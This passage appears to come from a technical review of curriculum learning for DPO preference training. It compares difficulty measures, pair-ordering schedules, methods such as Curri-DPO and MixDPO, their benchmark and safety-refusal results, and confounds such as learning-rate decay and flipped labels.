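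The score gap needs no extra computation if the dataset already contains ratings. Validation loss requires helper models, but it reflects how difficult a pair is for a language model. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use a third measure. They have the starting model answer each prompt, then turn its answer and the two recorded responses into embeddings. They subtract the answer's similarity to the rejected response from its similarity to the chosen one. A high result marks an easy pair, because the model's answer is already much closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

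The simplest schedule sorts the pairs and goes through them in order. A staged schedule divides the sorted pairs into groups and trains on one group at a time. A growing pool starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits the rest, drawing each batch at random from the pairs admitted so far. After t of T training steps, Kumar and colleagues admit the easiest share

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) · t/T + c₀²),

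where c₀, the starting share, is 1%. Half the pairs are in the pool after a quarter of the training, and the most difficult ones enter at the very end.

In staged training, the developer can also make the current model the new reference model after each stage. The two models are then identical, so every pair's margin returns to zero and its weight to 0.5. If three stages of similar pairs each reach a margin of 1, the total margin against the original reference model would be 3. At that margin, ordinary DPO gives a correctly labelled pair a weight of only 0.05. Updating the reference model therefore lets training continue long after ordinary DPO would have almost stopped.

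### Where a flipped pair lands

The six invented pairs below show how much the measure of difficulty matters. The margins come from a helper model that did not train on these pairs. Pair B is a clear comparison, but the judge accidentally swapped the two ratings, so its label is flipped.

| Pair | Score gap | Margin | Validation loss | Place by score gap | Place by validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
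| A: right answer, wrong answer | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| B: polite answer, insult (ratings swapped) | 2.75 | −1.8 | 1.95 | 2 | 6 |
| C: sound proof, proof with a hidden error | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 3 | 5 |
| D: full answer, partial answer | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 4 | 3 |
| E: two similar summaries | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 5 | 4 |
| F: two good answers, one in a style the model favours | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 6 | 1 |

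The judge's ratings reflect the error in the proof but the helper model's loss does not, so pair C is easy by score gap and difficult by validation loss. Pair F is difficult by score gap and easy by validation loss. The flipped pair comes last by validation loss but second by score gap, because its ratings were swapped along with its label, which leaves the gap unchanged. If only the label were flipped, the gap would be −2.75 and the pair would come last in both orders. In UltraFeedback, however, an error usually affects both the label and the ratings.

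A flipped label can do harm at either the start or the end of training. At the start, it has a weight of about 0.5, and the many correct pairs that follow can undo the damage. At the end, if the model favours the polite answer by a margin of 1.8, the flipped label has a weight of 0.86, and no later pairs correct it. A flipped label at the end is harmless only if training stops before reaching it or the updates have become very small.

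### The first curricula for preference pairs

Curri-DPO (Pattnaik et al., 2024) trains on preference pairs in three stages. It uses datasets such as UltraFeedback that have four responses to each prompt. A judge ranks the responses, and the best one is the chosen response in all three pairs. The rejected response is the worst one in the first stage, the third-best in the second and the second-best in the last. Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage and updates the reference model between stages.

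This measures difficulty only within a prompt, as Kumar and colleagues point out. In the earlier example of four rated responses, the gaps were 3.25, 1.75 and 0.25. If another prompt's ratings are 4, 3.75, 3.5 and 3.25, its "easy" pair has a gap of 0.75, smaller than the first prompt's medium gap of 1.75. Curri-DPO differs from DPO on one pair per prompt in the number of pairs and the reference model as well as the order, so a win over that baseline would not show that the order helped.

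*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applied the idea to image generators. A reward model ranks several images made from one text prompt. The method, Curriculum DPO, trains first on pairs of images far apart in the ranking and later on pairs close together. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026) adds a second curriculum for the model itself. DPO for diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, replaces log-probabilities with squared errors, so these results apply only loosely to language models.

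Dual-difficulty curriculum learning, from 2025, orders training pairs by both the complexity of the prompt and how hard the two responses are to tell apart. These can differ, since an advanced mathematics question is a complex prompt but its responses are easy to compare if one is absurd. In its inventors' tests, the method did better than DPO and earlier curricula on the MT-Bench, Vicuna and WizardLM prompt sets, and ordering by both kinds of difficulty helped. However, MT-Bench and Vicuna are too small to detect a narrow lead reliably.

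### MixDPO: imitating the chosen response

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, change the loss on difficult pairs as well as their place in the order. Their measure of difficulty is the score gap. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, DPO can lower the probability of both. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, sorted from easy to difficult. It then trains on the other 7,387 UltraFeedback pairs, about 12% of the dataset, with the ordinary fine-tuning loss

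−(1/L) · log π(y_c | x),

where L is the number of tokens in the chosen response. This loss ignores the rejected response. A flipped label on such a pair should do little harm, since the model then imitates a response that is almost as good.

The table shows the scores with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
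| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but with Llama it scored almost four points below DPO on Arena-Hard. The DPO models came from another team's public release, so they differed from the MixDPO models in training recipe as well as method.

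The threshold between easy and difficult pairs also had a large effect. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1, Llama's length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, below DPO's. At a threshold of 1.5, the win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training. Measuring difficulty with a reward model instead of the original ratings gave 7.1%, but that run used a tenth of the learning rate, which may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the whole dataset gave win rates below 3%, so such fine-tuning worked only as a short final stage.

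Pang and colleagues plot one gain from sorting the pairs and another from the imitation stage. The second comparison is well controlled. All its runs begin with the same DPO stage on the same sorted pairs, then either continue with DPO on the difficult (small-gap) pairs, imitate the chosen responses in those pairs, or stop. Imitation gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than stopping, which is evidence that small-gap pairs contain something useful. Because all these runs used the same order, the comparison cannot show whether sorting helped.

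### Random and sorted order on the same data

The best test of order comes from Kumar and colleagues, who trained models to refuse harmful requests. They started with versions of three open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, that lacked the built-in safety training. Each model trained on about 7,400 pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. The five methods below used the same pairs and the same number of training steps, except that on Yi the last method trained for four epochs per stage instead of five. Every result is an average over three seeds.

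The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests. The third column, calculated from the schedules, shows how much of the training goes to the harder half of the pairs.

| Method | Reference model | Training spent on the difficult half | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Fixed | 50% | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
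| Sorted order | Fixed | 50% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | Fixed | 25% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Updated twice | 50% | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Three stages, each with a growing pool | Updated twice | 42% | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The first two rows differ only in order. Sorting lowered the rate of harmful answers by about four points on average, and lowered it in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. It also lowered the success rate of both jailbreak attacks tested on every method, for all three models. The clearest change was for Llama on AdvBench, from 15.6% to 8.5%, with a standard deviation between seeds of at most one point. For Qwen, the differences were smaller than the variation between seeds. The share of held-out pairs that the models ranked correctly changed by no more than half a point.

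Order alone can therefore make a difference, at least to how well refusals generalise to new kinds of request. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that training on easy pairs gives similar results whether they are sorted or shuffled, because they had already removed the pairs with high validation loss. If a curriculum helps mainly by delaying difficult pairs, sorting the remaining pairs would make little difference.

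A similar pretraining test in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found that selection and order both matter. It took three curricula whose performance peaked before the end of training and kept only the data used up to the peak. Training on that subset in shuffled order gave better models than training on the full dataset in random order, and keeping the subset's original order gave even better models.

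### What else changes with the order?

The larger gains in the table come from methods that change more than the order. In a growing pool, easy pairs remain available throughout, while the most difficult ones become available when training is nearly over. Let d be a pair's place in the order, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the most difficult. Ignoring the small starting share, the pair enters the pool after a fraction d² of the training. The number of times the model sees it, compared with random order, is then

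∫ from d² to 1 of (1/√s) ds = 2(1 − d).

Over five epochs, the model trains on each of the easiest pairs about ten times and on the median pair five times. It trains on each pair in the most difficult tenth an average of 0.5 times, so most of these pairs never appear. The growing pool cut the rate of harmful answers by more than twice as much as sorting did, but part of that gain may come from dropping difficult pairs. Shuffling the same draws would show how much of the gain comes from order.

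Updating the reference model also complicates the question. Under Kumar and colleagues' full method, the gap between the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses grew to about 2.5 times its size under ordinary DPO. The full method also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points, which is consistent with the model having moved further from its starting point. None of the five methods updates the reference model between random groups of pairs, so the effect of the updates is unknown. Ordinary DPO with a smaller β would be another useful control, since it also lets the model move further.

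The learning rate may matter as much. Many recipes, including MixDPO's, lower it along a cosine curve. If it falls to zero, the part of training after a fraction a receives this share of the total learning rate:

(1 − a) − sin(πa)/π.

If the learning rate follows a cosine decay to zero, the second half of training receives 18% of the summed learning rate, the last quarter 2.5% and the last tenth 0.2%. In a single pass sorted from easy to hard, the most difficult tenth of the pairs therefore barely changes the model. Random order spreads the small updates over pairs of every difficulty.

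The same effect appears in pretraining, where developers often save their best data for the end. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a cosine schedule with one that keeps the learning rate constant until the last 10% of training and then lowers it. Adding more curated data during that last 10% gave the best score of all with the constant-then-lower schedule, but slightly lowered the score with the cosine schedule. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), early experiments with a cosine schedule also gave worse results when the target data came last than when it was spread evenly. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how to avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant near the end and averaging several late versions of the model. DPO researchers could do the same to test whether a sorted order still helps when difficult pairs get full-sized updates.

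Small late updates don't fully protect a model, however. In the sorted runs by Gao and colleagues, win rate still fell late in training when the learning rate was changed. A developer who keeps the best version from partway through such a run has in effect dropped the difficult pairs, so the gain comes from selection and early stopping.

Comparing methods before training ends can also exaggerate the benefit of a curriculum. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026), which doesn't use preference data, compares a curriculum with training that adds data at the same pace without ranking it by difficulty. After 20% of the data, accuracy was 69.8% with the curriculum and 61.1% without it. The gap narrowed as both approached the full dataset.

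Dividing training into stages can itself affect the results, for example if each stage restarts the learning rate. The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, also keeps a running average of recent gradients, which may carry over between stages or start afresh. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that curriculum experiments rarely separate such effects from those of data order.

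### Flipped labels and small datasets

None of these preference studies trains a language model on the same randomly flipped labels in both random and sorted order. Three experiments are similar, but each tests something else.

Gao and colleagues used their flipping test to check whether difficult pairs are mislabelled, not whether order matters. Pang and colleagues tested MixDPO under what they call "score noise" by swapping the most difficult tenth of the pairs with the next most difficult tenth, so that each group received the loss intended for the other. They left the preference labels unchanged. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, just below DPO's 9.4%. MixDPO therefore seems to depend on identifying the right pairs for imitation, although such a large drop from swapping neighbouring groups may also reflect variation between runs.

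Kumar and colleagues removed doubtful labels before training by keeping a pair only if GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe, which reduced 92,840 pairs to 10,931. They also tested the full method on a set of 45,175 pairs that they consider noisier, where it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% with Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% with Llama. Nobody knows the flip rate of that dataset, and these were single runs that compared only the full method with ordinary DPO.

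The evidence on small datasets is slightly better. Kumar and colleagues trained their full method on random subsets of the safety pairs, using one seed per subset. The table again shows the average rate of harmful answers.

| Method and share of the data | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100% | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Full method, 50% | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Full method, 75% | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Full method, 100% | 11.4% | 4.0% |

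When trained on three quarters of the pairs, the full method beat DPO trained on all of them. With half the pairs, it beat that DPO baseline on Llama but did much worse on Qwen. The experiment included no ordinary DPO runs on the smaller subsets, so these results don't show whether a curriculum becomes more useful as pairs become scarce. Single runs are also only a rough guide, since the full method averaged 4.0% on Qwen in this experiment and 13.3% in the three-seed experiment, which split the data slightly differently.

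On the noisier set, the full method did almost as well with half the pairs (24.4% harmful answers) as with all of them (23.2%). That set has nearly ten pairs per prompt, so removing half the pairs at random keeps most of the prompts, whereas halving a dataset with one pair per prompt would remove half its prompts.

Pang and colleagues also tested MixDPO on the small dpo-mix-7k dataset. Its length-controlled win rate was 9.2%, compared with 2.9% for DPO and 3.7% for the starting model. This comparison is fairer than the main one because they tuned the learning rate for each method. However, MixDPO changes both the order of the pairs and the loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

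A direct test would take only six training runs. A researcher could flip 20% of the labels at random and train the same model on the pairs in random order, sorted by validation loss, and sorted with the last fifth removed. Each version would run once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, with a fixed reference model and the same number of updates. If sorting helped only when the learning rate decayed, the benefit would come from smaller updates on the flipped pairs at the end, and removing those pairs would be simpler.
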